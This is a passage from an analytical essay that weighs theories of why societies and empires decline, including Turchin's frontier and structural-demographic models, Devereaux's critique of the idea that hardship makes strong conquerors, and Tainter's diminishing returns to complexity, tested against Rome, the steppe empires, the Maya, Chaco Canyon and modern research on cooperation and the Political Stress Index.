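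*Model 12*, a programming tutorial, rebuilds the simulation that Turchin published in 2003. The map is a grid of squares, and each square holds a group with a level of solidarity, *S*, between 0 and 1. If a group has at least one neighbour that belongs to a different empire, its solidarity grows at each time step:

S(t) = S(t−1) + r₀ · S(t−1) · (1 − S(t−1))

If all of its neighbours belong to its own empire, its solidarity shrinks:

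S(t) = S(t−1) − δ · S(t−1)

Turchin set r₀ to 0.2 and δ to 0.1. With these values, a frontier group whose solidarity starts at 0.1 passes 0.5 after twelve steps and reaches 0.9 after twenty-two. A group in the interior loses half its solidarity in about seven steps. Solidarity on the frontier grows slowly at first because a few cooperators can achieve little among many free-riders, and it grows faster as cooperators find one another.

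Groups then attack their neighbours. The power of a group depends on the empire it belongs to:

P = A · S̄ · e^(−d/h)

*A* is the number of squares in the empire, S̄ is their average solidarity, *d* is the group's distance from the empire's centre, and *h* sets how quickly power fades with distance. An attacker wins the square if its power exceeds the defender's by more than a fixed margin. If an empire's average solidarity falls below a very low threshold, the empire breaks up.

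All three parts of this equation have counterparts in *The Muqaddimah*. Ibn Khaldun says that a dynasty's strength depends on the number of its supporters and on their solidarity, and that its power weakens towards its borders like ripples spreading across water.

The equations produce a cycle even if the empire never grows richer, because expansion itself causes the decline. As a cohesive frontier group expands, more of its territory lies in the safe interior, where solidarity decays. Average solidarity falls, distant provinces become harder to hold, and a new group on the edge of the empire takes over.

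None of the equations includes wealth, so they imply that a group would keep its solidarity beside a dangerous neighbour and lose it in the middle of a large empire, whether it was rich or poor. Ibn Khaldun's cases can't show whether poverty or danger sustained solidarity, because his desert tribes were poor and also lived in constant danger.

### What the frontier tests found

Turchin tested the theory on Europe in *Historical Dynamics* (2003). He divided the continent into fifty cultural regions and followed them from the first century to 1900. For each century, he scored the strength of any frontier in each region by differences in religion, language and way of life, and by the intensity of warfare. Regions that had spent a long time on a strong frontier were much more likely to produce large states than regions that had not, though there were exceptions. Turchin has since put the maps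 for the test online in *The Metaethnic Frontier Theory*, in nineteen panels.

The result supports the claim that location matters, but it is weaker evidence about solidarity. Turchin didn't measure how cohesive people on the frontier were, but inferred it from where they lived. Because warfare was part of his frontier score, the result could also mean that frequent wars produce large states by some other route, for example by forcing rulers to raise taxes and build armies. He also scored the frontiers himself, knowing which regions had later produced empires. The test covers only how states form, so it doesn't show that solidarity later decayed in the interior, which is the part of the theory that explains decline.

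*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) describes a larger test, a simulation of Africa and Eurasia between 1500 BC and AD 1500. In the model, the institutions that hold large societies together are hard to maintain, and they spread through war. War is most intense where chariots and cavalry have arrived and the land isn't too rugged. The simulated map of large states looked much like the real one, and Turchin reports in *Can math explain history* that the model accounted for two-thirds of the variation. The match is impressive, but the researchers supplied the historical spread of military technology, which helped determine where war would be fiercest. Like the European test, this one explains where large states formed but little about why they weakened.

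### Hard times and strong men

Most people now meet the theory of decadence in a simpler form. "Hard times create strong men", wrote the American novelist G. Michael Hopf. In his version of the cycle, those men bring prosperity, the men who grow up in it are weak, and their weakness brings the hardship back. The military historian Bret Devereaux breaks this idea into four claims in *The Fremen Mirage, Part I*, a post on his blog ACOUP. The claims are that poor and unsettled peoples are tougher than rich ones, that this makes them better fighters, that they therefore conquer their richer neighbours, and that they then grow soft and are conquered themselves. He names the belief after the Fremen, the desert warriors in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* who defeat the armies of a galactic empire.

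The theory fits prehistory poorly, because numbers and organisation mattered more than toughness in both the spread of farming and the formation of the first states. Farming began in places that were already rich in food, and in most regions it spread because farmers pushed hunter-gatherers off the good land. The hunter-gatherers who held out long enough to take up farming themselves lived on coasts with plenty of food, in Spain and around the Baltic, where there were enough of them to resist. The first states also formed in the richest farming regions, such as Egypt and Mesopotamia.

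Rome is a better test because its wars against poorer peoples are well documented over more than eight centuries. ACOUP's *The Fremen Mirage, Part II* covers the period from the Gallic sack of Rome in about 390 BC to the end of the western empire in AD 476. Devereaux chose these dates to favour Rome's enemies, since the period starts with one sack of the city and includes two more. He counts seven winners: the Gauls who sacked Rome in 390 BC, the Visigoths, the Ostrogoths, the Vandals, the Franks, the Alamanni, and the Angles, Saxons and Jutes, whom he counts together. All but the Gauls succeeded after 378. He also describes how Rome defeated around forty peoples, some of whom it wiped out. The Alamanni got their land only as the empire fell apart, after at least six failed invasions.

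The tally slightly overstates Rome's success. In AD 9 an alliance of Germanic tribes destroyed three legions, and Rome never achieved its aim of ruling as far as the Elbe, but the tally doesn't count the alliance as a winner. It also gives a small tribe the same weight as a large confederation. Still, adding a few more winners wouldn't change the result much. According to ACOUP, these enemies usually outnumbered Roman armies, so size alone can't explain Rome's record. At Strasbourg in 357, more than five centuries after Romans began to complain about their own softness, a Roman army crushed the Alamanni.

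This is strong evidence against the claim that poor peoples fight better, but weaker evidence against Ibn Khaldun, who expected a dynasty to beat its challengers while it was strong and to lose only once it was old. He also gave the advantage to the wilder group only if the two sides were about equal in number, strength and solidarity. Testing his version requires checking whether Rome's wealth preceded its military decline by a plausible interval.

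### Did luxury ruin Rome?

Roman writers thought so. Cato the Elder complained about luxury in the early second century BC, and Polybius seems to have worried about the effects of success a few decades later. Sallust blamed greed and luxury for the troubles of the Republic in the 30s BC. Around AD 100, Tacitus held up the simple virtues of the Germans as a reproach to Rome. But Sallust wrote five centuries before the western empire ended, and Cato more than six.

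Archaeologists can roughly track Roman wealth by counting shipwrecks, which indicate how much trade crossed the Mediterranean, and by measuring the lead that silver smelting left in Greenland's ice. Neither measure is exact. For example, divers have explored the coast of France more thoroughly than that of Lebanon, and wrecks became harder to find when merchants switched from clay jars to wooden barrels. But ACOUP finds that these and other kinds of evidence give the same broad picture.

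| Period | Prosperity | Military record |
|---|---|---|
| 200–100 BC | Rising | Rome wins long wars in Spain and northern Italy |
| 100 BC–AD 14 | At or near its peak | Rome conquers Gaul, but fights repeated civil wars |
| 14–235 | High | The frontiers hold; Rome adds Britain and Dacia |
| 235–284 | Disrupted | Civil war and invasion split the empire for a time |
| 284–378 | Stable at a lower level | Rome regains its old borders and mostly holds them |
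| 378–476 | Collapsing in the west | The western empire loses its provinces |

Rome was most powerful while it was getting richer, and it lost the west after it had become poorer. Arguing that luxury does its harm slowly doesn't resolve this, because the mechanism is supposed to work on the founders' grandchildren and the delay was several centuries. The third-century crisis also fits the theory poorly. The empire had been rich for some three hundred years by then, and it recovered without its people first returning to a hard peasant life.

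After 395, the eastern and western halves of the Roman Empire had separate courts but shared laws, traditions and several enemies. The east stayed prosperous and kept nearly all of its territory through the fifth century, while the poorer west collapsed. Geography helped the east, since Constantinople was extremely hard to capture and shielded the rich provinces of Asia and Egypt from invaders in the Balkans. Even so, if luxury had been the main cause of collapse, the east should have fallen first.

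Edward Gibbon did more than anyone to make decadence the standard explanation for Rome's fall, but when he called the decline "the natural and inevitable effect of immoderate greatness", he meant the strain of size and conquest as well as the effects of prosperity. Almost no specialist now explains the fall by moral decay. Historians debate how much weight to give civil wars, lost tax revenue, pressure from the Huns and the growing strength of Rome's neighbours. Persia, a rival on Rome's own scale, also tied down troops that the western frontiers needed.

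Devereaux attributes Rome's defeats mainly to changes among its neighbours. During the third century, small tribes along the Rhine and Danube had merged into larger kingdoms. Their kings copied Roman methods of government, and their soldiers used Roman equipment. On this view, they began to win because they had become more like the Romans. Turchin's theory also places the threat on the frontier, where it predicts that strong new groups will form. Neither explanation depends on the invaders being poor.

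Army recruitment is a better argument for Ibn Khaldun's side. By the second century most legionaries came from the provinces rather than Italy, so the empire's wealthy centre no longer defended itself. When a reader raised this objection, Devereaux replied that legionaries still had to be Roman citizens until 212, and that the west relied most on hired tribal armies after 378, when it was losing. That addresses the idea that barbarian recruits kept Rome strong, but it doesn't show that Italians remained good soldiers. Many of the emperors who ended the third-century crisis were career officers from the Danube provinces. This fits a theory in which solidarity and military skill come from the frontier, and it suggests that a rich society can lose both at its centre and still be well defended.

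The end of the Republic fits Ibn Khaldun's theory even better. Less than a century after Rome defeated its last great rival in the Mediterranean, its ruling families were raising armies against each other, much as he would expect of victors who no longer needed to share. The crisis Sallust described was real, and it destroyed the Republic, but the Roman state survived and kept conquering its neighbours throughout.

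### The steppe conquerors

The best cases for Ibn Khaldun's theory come from the grasslands that run from Ukraine to Mongolia. Nomads from this region repeatedly conquered settled countries far richer than their own. The Mongols took northern China in 1234, Baghdad in 1258 and southern China in 1279. Ibn Khaldun met one of the last great conquerors of this kind, Tamerlane, outside Damascus in 1401, and saw Tamerlane's career as confirmation of the theory.

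Some of the dynasties these conquerors founded also ended well within Ibn Khaldun's three generations. The Mongols lost China in 1368, less than ninety years after they finished conquering it. Their kingdom in Persia lasted about eighty years before rival factions tore it apart.

Steppe nomads, however, had an advantage that other poor peoples lacked. Every man herded animals on horseback and hunted with a bow, so daily work trained him for war, and a tribe could send most of its men to fight. A peasant or a poor hill farmer got no such training. This partly supports Ibn Khaldun, because conquerors who settled in cities did lose the skills that had brought them there. But those skills came from practice in a particular kind of warfare, and hardship in general wouldn't have restored them.

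The way these dynasties ended also departs from the cycle. The man who drove the Mongols out of China was a peasant from the settled south, not the leader of a fresh tribe from the steppe. The Manchus, who conquered China from the north-east in 1644, ruled it until 1912. More than a century after their conquest, when they were very rich, they destroyed the Zunghars, the last great nomad power. By then settled states had cannon and could supply large armies far out on the steppe, so nomads stopped conquering empires even though they were as hardy as ever.

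### Does danger make people cooperate?

Turchin and Ibn Khaldun both assume that a common threat draws people together, and researchers have tested this among people who lived through recent wars. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer et al., 2016) reviewed nearly twenty studies that together covered more than forty countries. People who had suffered more violence tended to participate more in community groups and local politics, and they were often more generous in experiments with real money.

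Cooperative people may be more likely to become victims in the first place, perhaps because they stay to defend their village. *From Violence to Voting* (Blattman 2009) avoids this problem by studying northern Uganda, where a rebel army abducted young people more or less at random. Those abducted were later more likely to vote and to become community leaders than others of the same age from the same places.

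The extra cooperation doesn't seem to extend to outsiders. In 2014 Bauer and other colleagues published experiments in which children and adults in Georgia and Sierra Leone chose how to divide rewards with someone else. People most affected by war were more willing to share equally with members of their own group, but not with outsiders. The effect was strongest in those who had been between about seven and twenty years old during the fighting. This is close to asabiyya as Ibn Khaldun describes it, a loyalty that people form by growing up together in danger and that makes them better at fighting everyone else.

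Results also vary with the kind of war. In Tajikistan, where neighbours had fought on opposite sides, Alessandra Cassar and colleagues (2013) found that people who had experienced more violence trusted others in their own community less. Charlotte Fiedler (2023) reviewed the later research and concluded that violence usually increases political participation but often damages trust, and that its effects on cooperation are mixed. War may unite a group against an outside enemy, as Turchin's theory requires, but it divides a group when neighbours fight each other.

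These studies mostly compare poor people with other poor people, so the differences they find come from violence rather than poverty. That fits Turchin's emphasis on threat better than it fits the idea that hard living builds character. The studies don't test either theory's other claim, that solidarity fades in safety or comfort. To test that, researchers would have to follow groups through decades of peace and compare those that grew rich with those that stayed poor.

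## Do complex societies collapse under their own costs?

Tainter argues that a society becomes vulnerable when the institutions it built to solve its problems use more and more resources and achieve less and less. This can happen without anyone becoming soft or disloyal. On his theory, a large new source of wealth is the best remedy. Falling returns are easy to find in particular activities, such as farming and research, but it is much harder to show that they have brought down a whole society, and the mathematical models that others have built on the theory don't show this.

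### How solutions become a burden

Officials, soldiers, priests and engineers eat food that other people grow. When a harvest fails or a neighbour attacks, a society usually responds by adding something, such as a granary with clerks to run it, a canal or a permanent army. This may well solve the problem, but the society then has to spend food and labour on the addition every year.

People also try the cheapest solutions first. As England's population grew, farmers cleared the forests, and households and workshops turned from wood to coal, which was dirtier and cost more to produce and deliver. As miners exhausted the shallow seams and dug deeper, the mines flooded, and the owners eventually needed steam engines to pump out the water.

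Farming in southern Mesopotamia followed the same pattern. Around 2100 BC the kings of the Third Dynasty of Ur expanded irrigation, and the extra water brought salt up into the soil. According to Tainter, farmers were soon sowing twice as much seed per hectare as in earlier centuries, yet the harvest per hectare had fallen from 2,030 litres of grain to 1,134. By 1700 BC it was down to 718.

Tainter draws the general pattern as a curve showing how the benefits of complexity change as a society becomes more complex. The benefits rise steeply at first, then level off, peak and decline. Far enough past the peak, a society gets no more from its institutions than it did when they were much simpler and used far fewer resources.

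An invented kingdom shows how this works. Each layer of administration costs it 10 units of grain a year.

| Layers | Total benefit | Benefit added by the last layer | Total cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 65 | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| 3 | 77 | 12 | 30 | 47 |
| 4 | 82 | 5 | 40 | 42 |
| 5 | 80 | −2 | 50 | 30 |

Returns start to fall with the second layer, but the second and third are still worth having because each adds more than the 10 units it costs, while the fourth isn't. With five layers the kingdom has a surplus of 30 units, the same as with one, so it can no longer absorb a drought or war costing 40 units, as it could with three. Its provinces also have less reason to stay, since they could live as well under one layer of local government.

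A sensible king would stop at three layers. Tainter thinks societies go further because problems keep arriving, and most new spending only restores what the latest problem took away. Farmers in a crowded country usually can't move away from trouble, as foragers often can. The society uses up its spare capacity on running costs and has nothing in reserve when a large shock comes. Meanwhile, its taxpayers get less and less for their money, so some try to break away and others stop caring who rules them.

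External threats create a difficulty for the theory that complex societies collapse under their own costs. If an enemy becomes twice as strong and a state doubles its army to stay equally safe, the state is worse off because of the enemy, not its own complexity. Evidence of falling returns to complexity has to show that the same problem became more expensive to solve.

### Rome's army and its coins

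Tainter's most detailed example is the western Roman Empire. Under the Republic, conquest more than paid for itself. In 167 BC the Romans seized the treasury of Macedonia and stopped taxing themselves. The annexation of Pergamon, in what is now western Turkey, doubled the state's budget to 200 million sesterces in 130 BC, and Pompey raised it to 340 million after he conquered Syria in 63 BC.

But an army can loot a treasury only once, and the new province then needs a garrison for centuries. Rome also ran out of neighbours worth conquering, since Persia was too strong and Germany too poor. After Augustus largely ended the expansion, the state had to live on its yearly income, most of which came from farming.

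The Roman Empire's biggest expense was the army. Augustus kept 25 legions and paid each legionary 225 denarii (silver coins) a year. Two centuries later Septimius Severus had 33 legions and paid 400 denarii, and his son Caracalla raised the pay to 600. Tax rates rarely changed and the government seldom borrowed, so emperors who ran short of money put less silver in the coins. Nero began the practice in AD 64. The denarius was about 92 per cent silver in his reign, 76 per cent under Marcus Aurelius and 58 per cent under Severus.

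Marcus Aurelius, who ruled from 161 to 180, faced the first severe test. A plague lasted about fifteen years and killed up to a third of the people in some areas, while Germanic tribes attacked from the north. He used up the treasury's savings, auctioned palace valuables, raised new taxes and debased the coinage. In Tainter's view, the empire was too stretched to cope with a shock. Yet the previous emperor had left savings of 675 million denarii, more than five times Augustus's annual revenue. An empire that could save so much after a century and a half of supposedly poor returns wasn't obviously in trouble. A plague on that scale would also have strained any state.

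The Roman Empire nearly broke up between 235 and 284, when it had at least 27 recognised emperors and far more usurpers. Diocletian, who took power in 284, rescued it with a larger and more expensive army and government. The army grew from about 300,000 before the crisis to between 500,000 and 600,000 under Diocletian and Constantine, and the civil service may have doubled. By then the coins were worth so little that the government collected taxes in goods or bullion instead. A measure of wheat that had cost half a denarius in the second century sold for more than 10,000 denarii in Egypt in 338.

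Farmers paid for most of this. They owed the land tax even on fields they hadn't planted, and a village had to cover the taxes of people who had left. By the 370s farmers had abandoned between a third and a half of the arable land in some provinces. The state tied tenants to the estates they farmed and made sons follow their fathers' occupations. Some of its subjects preferred the invaders. In 378, for example, miners in the Balkans went over to the Visigoths as a group. The Germanic kingdoms that replaced Roman rule in the west had much smaller governments, and Tainter says they resisted invasion better.

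The fourth century is the strongest part of Tainter's case, because the Roman state roughly doubled its army and administration and got no more security than before. But Rome's neighbours had merged into larger kingdoms by then, and its own generals kept fighting one another. Stronger enemies could explain the larger army as easily as falling returns.

The coins are weaker evidence than they look. A legionary under Severus received a third more denarii than one under Domitian a century earlier, but about 14 per cent less silver, assuming the coins weighed the same. At least part of the rise in military pay therefore only made up for the debasement. The depletion of Rome's mines in Spain may also have caused silver to run short. Tainter's book never mentions this depletion, as Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018) point out in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*. Roman metal production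 fell sharply during the third-century crisis, though this doesn't show which caused the other.

Diocletian's reforms also applied in the eastern half of the empire, which survived the fifth century. This fits the theory reasonably well, because the east was richer and could bear the same burden more easily. The emperor Valens had also stopped tax increases there, while taxes in the west stayed crushing. Constantinople's position could also explain the east's survival, so the comparison isn't decisive.

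### The Maya and Chaco Canyon

Tainter's other two detailed cases come from archaeology. The Maya cities of the southern lowlands, in and around what is now northern Guatemala, competed with one another for centuries. He thinks they built temples and carved scenes of tortured captives partly to frighten rivals, since they had no large standing armies. No city could safely stop, and the burden fell on farmers, whose skeletons show widespread malnutrition. Nineteen cities put up dated monuments in 790, but only three did in 830.

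The population fell by a million or more within about a century. This is hard to explain if the cities had been taking more from the farmers than they gave back, because the farmers should then have done better without them. Tainter suggests that farming had damaged the land, or that nobody could run the intensive fields without the old rulers. But the second explanation weakens the argument that the rulers took more than they gave, because it means they had been providing something vital.

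The clearest example of falling returns is Chaco Canyon, in dry north-western New Mexico. From about 900 its people built large stone Great Houses with many storerooms, and communities across the region seem to have pooled their food, since one place might have a surplus when the rains failed in another. The early Great Houses outside the canyon were about 54 kilometres apart on average, mostly on varied land around the edge of the basin. By about 1100 the average distance had fallen to 17 kilometres, and many of the new houses stood in the poor, uniform interior. Close neighbours tend to suffer the same droughts, so each new member added to the burden of the system but provided little extra protection.

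The Chaco case avoids the problem with Rome, because pooling food would have become worse insurance even if droughts had not become more severe. Communities began to leave, and the system broke down during a long drought in the twelfth century, although it had survived several earlier ones. The weakness of the case is that Chaco left no written records, so archaeologists have to infer the pooling of food from storerooms, roads and imported pots.

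### Why new wealth helps

Tainter thinks the best way to put off collapse is to find what he calls an energy subsidy. Ancient states usually got one by conquest, and industrial societies got theirs from coal, oil and nuclear power. If the invented kingdom with five layers found a source of 40 extra units a year, its surplus would rise from 30 to 70 and it could survive the shock that would otherwise ruin it. AI might also raise a society's surplus by reducing the resources that administration uses.

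Abundance therefore protects a society, and the risk is that its commitments will outlast the wealth. Roman citizens had lived on plunder for so long that they resented the 5 per cent inheritance tax Augustus introduced to pay for soldiers' retirement. The plunder had stopped, but the soldiers still needed their pensions. A steady flow of wealth is much safer than a single windfall.

Tainter adds that the relief is temporary, because a society with more energy takes on more complexity until returns fall again. He doesn't say how long this takes. Fossil fuels have already supported rising complexity for more than two centuries.

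### Models that collapse

Bardi and colleagues model a society as a chain of stocks. Natural resources feed the economy, the economy feeds a bureaucracy, and all of them produce pollution. The flow between two stocks depends on the size of both, so a growing economy uses up its resources faster. When they plot production against the size of the bureaucracy, production rises and then falls, much as in Tainter's curve. During the decline, a bureaucracy of a given size goes with less production than it did during the growth, so cutting it back doesn't restore the earlier prosperity.

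The main version of the model assumes that resources never renew themselves, so everything in it must eventually run down. A simpler version, with only resources and an economy, produces the same kind of curve without a separate bureaucracy. Depletion alone can therefore produce the pattern that Tainter attributes to complexity, and one can't tell from the shape of the curve whether depletion or complexity was responsible. Bardi and colleagues say that their models aren't meant to describe particular historical cases.

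Administration does the damage in a simulation by Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*. It contains 400 family lines, all of them labourers at first, with random links between them. A labourer linked to an administrator becomes more productive, but administrators produce nothing. Total output is

E = R · (L + C^1.05),

where *L* is the number of labourers without an administrator, *C* is the number with one, and *R* measures how good the year is, with 1 as the maximum. The society needs 400 units. Whenever it falls short, it turns one more labourer into an administrator.

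This works well at first. If one administrator could coordinate the other 399 people, output in a perfect year would rise from 400 units to about 538. But most labourers soon have an administrator, and further appointments only reduce the number of labourers. Once there are 100 administrators, even a perfect year yields only 399 units. From then on the society falls short at every step and appoints another administrator, until no labourers are left.

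The society in the model collapses because it responds to every shortage by appointing another administrator and never dismisses any. Schunck and colleagues defend this rule by citing Tainter's view that societies rarely simplify themselves on purpose. When they let people switch roles at random, at an average of at least one switch per step, the society usually lasted a very long time. But in the example they show, about half the population were administrators and output was only about half of what the society needed. Making coordinated workers more productive also delayed the collapse, as Tainter would expect.

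Neither model tries to match the history of real empires in any detail. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, do try, by fitting one equation to the territory of fourteen empires:

x′ = r · x · (1 − e^(αt))

Here *x* is the empire's territory as a share of its maximum, x′ is its rate of change, *r* is the early growth rate, and *t* is the number of years since the peak (negative before it). The term e^(αt) represents the burden of running the empire, which grows at rate α. Long before the peak, the burden is close to zero, so the empire grows at a rate of about *r*. At the peak, the burden equals 1 and growth stops. After that, the burden exceeds 1 and the empire shrinks.

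The best fit for Britain puts the peak in 1923, with *r* at 1.3 per cent a year and a burden that doubles about every ten years. The fitted empire is growing by a little over 1 per cent a year thirty years before the peak and shrinking by almost 10 per cent a year thirty years after it. The typical error across the fourteen empires is between 3 and 11 per cent of peak territory.

The close fit is weak evidence about why empires decline, because whenever α is positive, the equation always makes territory rise, peak and then fall towards zero. The burden also grows over time regardless of the empire's size, so halting expansion or giving away half the provinces would not change it. In Tainter's theory, by contrast, costs grow because a society keeps adding institutions.

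The sample is selected on the outcome, since all fourteen empires fell. Roman and colleagues also exclude empires that don't fit a single rise and fall. They leave out the Ottomans, who reformed their institutions and faced strong rivals, and Rome, the theory's main historical case, partly because of its long plateau. They include Nazi Germany and Napoleonic France, although coalitions of enemies destroyed both.

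Roman and colleagues also smoothed some of the data before fitting the curve, removing sudden drops as probable quirks of record-keeping. These included a 90 per cent fall in Portugal's territory between 1820 and 1822, and a fall in the Mongols' territory from 24 to 11 million square kilometres in a single year. But Portugal did lose Brazil, which declared independence in 1822. Ciliberti's finding that shorter-lived empires typically kept their territory to the end is also evidence against a smooth decline.

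Only three of the fourteen cases provide evidence that the burden is administrative, and each uses a different measure. For Britain it is the number of colonial officials, which grew by 5 to 7 per cent a year. For Qing China it is government spending, and for Nazi Germany it is the square root of national output, which isn't obviously a burden. The fitted values of α are also unlikely to measure the same thing in every case. They imply that the burden of running Imperial Japan doubled every month, while that of the Islamic caliphate took about 1,300 years to double. Over the three centuries of data on the caliphate, its burden would have grown by less than a fifth.

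### Measuring complexity, and escaping its costs

Historians can count soldiers and officials, but they have no common unit for everything a society's institutions consume and provide. Tainter himself says that a quantitative test is impossible for the ancient societies that collapsed, because none of them kept detailed enough records. He instead tries to show that one explanation fits three very different societies. But all three collapsed, and he also needs to show that similar societies with better returns did not.

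Measurement is a problem even with modern records. Tainter notes that the United States spent 3.3 per cent of its national product on health care in 1930, when life expectancy was 59.7 years, and 10.5 per cent in 1982, when it was 74.5. Comparing life expectancy with the share spent, he finds that the productivity of health care fell by more than 57 per cent. But he credits health care with every year that people lived in 1930, including those they would have lived without doctors. Many people would think almost fifteen extra years of life well worth another 7 per cent of national product, although better food and sanitation also account for some of the gain.

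A more basic objection is that inventions can reset the curve, as the steam engine did. Tainter replies that ancient societies had little surplus to spend on research, and that research also has falling returns. American companies employed 5.6 times as many researchers in 1954 as in 1930, but corporate patents rose by only 23 per cent between the late 1930s and the late 1950s. The economist Fritz Machlup, who compiled much of the patent data Tainter uses, thought that the growth of military research, which seldom leads to patents, explained most of the decline in patents per researcher. Tainter answers that patents per scientist and engineer had been falling since 1900, and that inventions per researcher later fell in nearly all of fifty countries, many of which did little military research.

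Later work supports him with a better measure than patents. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving because the industry could afford the extra researchers. Returns can fall for decades without causing a crisis if a society grows rich enough to keep spending more.

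Research effort can't keep growing for ever if only people do the research. Tainter cites the economist F. M. Scherer, who observed that if research spending must grow by 4 or 5 per cent a year to raise productivity by 2 per cent, everyone will eventually have to be a scientist. This argument and Bloom's figures date from before AI did much research.

In 2004, Tainter reviewed *Historical Dynamics* for *Nature*, and he and Turchin disagreed over whose theory makes testable predictions. Turchin has the stronger claim because his later work on unrest uses quantities such as wages and state debt, which researchers can look up for the decades before a crisis. Tainter predicts that returns will fall before a collapse and that new energy will delay it, but he doesn't say how far they must fall before a society collapses. If a society survives, his supporters can usually point to some new resource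 that saved it. A fairer test would track one recorded cost, such as tax per head, and one benefit, such as safety from raids, in societies that faced similar threats, and check whether those with the worst returns were the ones that collapsed.

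## Does Turchin's model explain and predict unrest?

Turchin's theory accounts well for crises in several farming societies. In industrial countries, his best-known forecast was right about the direction of events, but there is little evidence for its central idea, that a surplus of would-be elites drives unrest.

### From revolutions to cycles

In the mid-seventeenth century, England, the Ottoman Empire and Ming China all fell into rebellion or civil war. In *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991), Jack Goldstone argued that population growth had strained all three in similar ways. He compared revolutions to earthquakes, in which pressure builds slowly until a small event releases it. Researchers may be able to measure the pressure even though nobody can reliably predict the trigger.

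Turchin and the Russian historian Sergey Nefedov extended this into a theory of whole cycles in *Secular Cycles* (2009), where "secular" means lasting for centuries. One of their cases is England under the Tudors and Stuarts, where the population roughly doubled between the early sixteenth century and 1640, to about five million, while the supply of land barely grew. Rents and food prices rose much faster than wages. This hurt labourers but helped landowners, who collected higher rents and paid less for labour.

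The landowning class therefore grew faster than the population. More families sent their sons to universities and the law courts to compete for positions, but the number of positions didn't keep up. Meanwhile, inflation raised the crown's costs faster than its revenue, and Charles I quarrelled with Parliament over taxes. When war came in 1642, both sides had ambitious gentlemen to lead them and plenty of poor men to recruit. After the war, the population stopped growing, real wages recovered and competition for office eased. By the early eighteenth century the country was fairly stable, and another cycle could begin.

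Some of these crises happen without popular hardship. The Black Death killed at least a third of the English in 1348–49, and the survivors could demand much higher wages. By the fifteenth century labourers were eating better than their ancestors had, yet the nobility fought the Wars of the Roses. Turchin and Nefedov argue that this happened because landowners' incomes had fallen along with the population, while there were still too many nobles for the estates and offices available. Unrest continued until the wars and falling incomes had reduced the number of nobles. If Turchin and Nefedov are right, a country whose ordinary people are prospering can still have a civil war.

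In *Ages of Discord* (2016), Turchin applied the theory to the United States, replacing the shortage of land with a shortage of jobs. When too many workers compete for jobs, pay falls behind output. More of the gains go to employers and investors, more people become rich, and some of them seek political power. He finds this pattern before the Civil War and again from the 1970s.

### The evidence from farming societies

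Turchin and Korotayev (2020) report in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* that researchers have used the theory to study about twenty crises in detail, most of them in farming societies. The cases include the end of the Roman Republic, the French Wars of Religion and Russia's Time of Troubles. Turchin and Korotayev concede that the earliest tests were partly circular, because Goldstone had used some of the same data to build the theory. They argue that later studies avoided this problem by using evidence the theorists hadn't seen.

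The list includes only crises, so its cases were selected on the outcome. This is less serious than in Glubb's table, because many of these studies follow a country for decades before its crisis and can compare the quiet years with the violent ones. But they can't show how often the same pressures built up elsewhere without leading to a crisis.

*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* avoids choosing cases by hand. It simulates Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BC to AD 1500, with states that break down as their elites run out of positions. The elites are warriors, and their positions in each region equal 5 per cent of what its farmland can support. Civil war breaks out when they fill 85 per cent of the positions in any region. All the largest empires in the simulation end in civil war, because they have few neighbours strong enough to annex them.

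The simulated map accounts for 73 per cent of the variation in where large states stood over the three thousand years. The match is impressive, but it is weak evidence about what causes collapse. The 85 per cent threshold is an assumption, so the model can't show that surplus elites start civil wars. Turchin's 2013 simulation, in which states lost their cooperative institutions at random, did almost as well without this mechanism. The newer model also fails for Europe after AD 500, where it produces a few giant empires instead of many smaller states.

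The consequences of a crisis are much harder to predict. In *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) compared 168 crises from prehistory to the industrial age and recorded consequences such as warfare, epidemics and constitutional reform. These consequences were uncorrelated with one another, and the researchers, who included Turchin, concluded that there is no typical crisis. The finding is compatible with Turchin's theory, which is mainly about why pressure builds, but it means that forecasters can't tell from high pressure whether to expect a massacre or a new constitution.

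*Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Turchin and others, 2025) examines four societies, including early Republican Rome and mid-nineteenth-century England, that relieved the pressure through reform and avoided the worst outcomes.

The theory is a credible account of why crises became more likely in farming societies, especially in early modern Europe, where good records of prices and wages survive. There is evidence from several countries that the number of elites grew faster than their opportunities, which helps to explain cases such as the Wars of the Roses that popular hardship can't. The theory is much less useful for predicting when a crisis will start or how it will end.

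### How the index works

Turchin's Political Stress Index turns the theory into a number. Goldstone devised the original version, and Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, adapted it for the modern United States. The index, Ψ, is the product of three terms:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

MMP is mass mobilisation potential, or how ready ordinary people are to join in unrest:

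MMP = (1/w) × (N_urb/N) × A

Here *w* is the relative wage, a typical worker's pay divided by GDP per person. N_urb is the number of people living in cities, *N* is the total population, and *A* is the share of the population aged 20 to 29. The model includes city dwellers because people can organise more easily in cities, and young adults because they are easier to radicalise.

EMP is elite mobilisation potential:

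EMP = (1/ε) × E/(sN) = (1/s) × (e/ε)

*E* is the number of elites, *e* is their share of the population (E/N), ε is their average income divided by GDP per person, and *s* is the number of government employees per head of population. The term rises when elites have less income each, or when more of them compete for each government job. Turchin assumes that *s* changes little, so the result depends mostly on e/ε.

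SFD is state fiscal distress:

SFD = (Y/G) × (1 − T)

*Y* is the national debt, *G* is GDP, and *T* is the share of people who trust the government.

The economic quantities in the index are all relative to output, so abundance alone has no effect on it. If GDP, wages, elite incomes and the national debt all doubled while the population stayed the same, the index wouldn't change.

The elite term is the disputed part. Turchin didn't measure the number of American elites or their incomes. He calculated both from the relative wage. The elite share changes each year at the rate

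de/dt = μ₀ × (w₀ − w)/w

where w₀ is the relative wage at which as many people leave the elite as join it, and μ₀ sets how fast people move. Lower wages therefore produce more elites. Their average relative income is whatever output remains after workers' pay, divided among them:

ε = (1 − λw)/e

where λ is the share of the population in the labour force. Putting this into the elite term gives e/ε = e²/(1 − λw), so elite numbers count twice. If they double while wages stay the same, the formula halves each elite's relative income and the elite term quadruples. Real elites might do better or worse than that:

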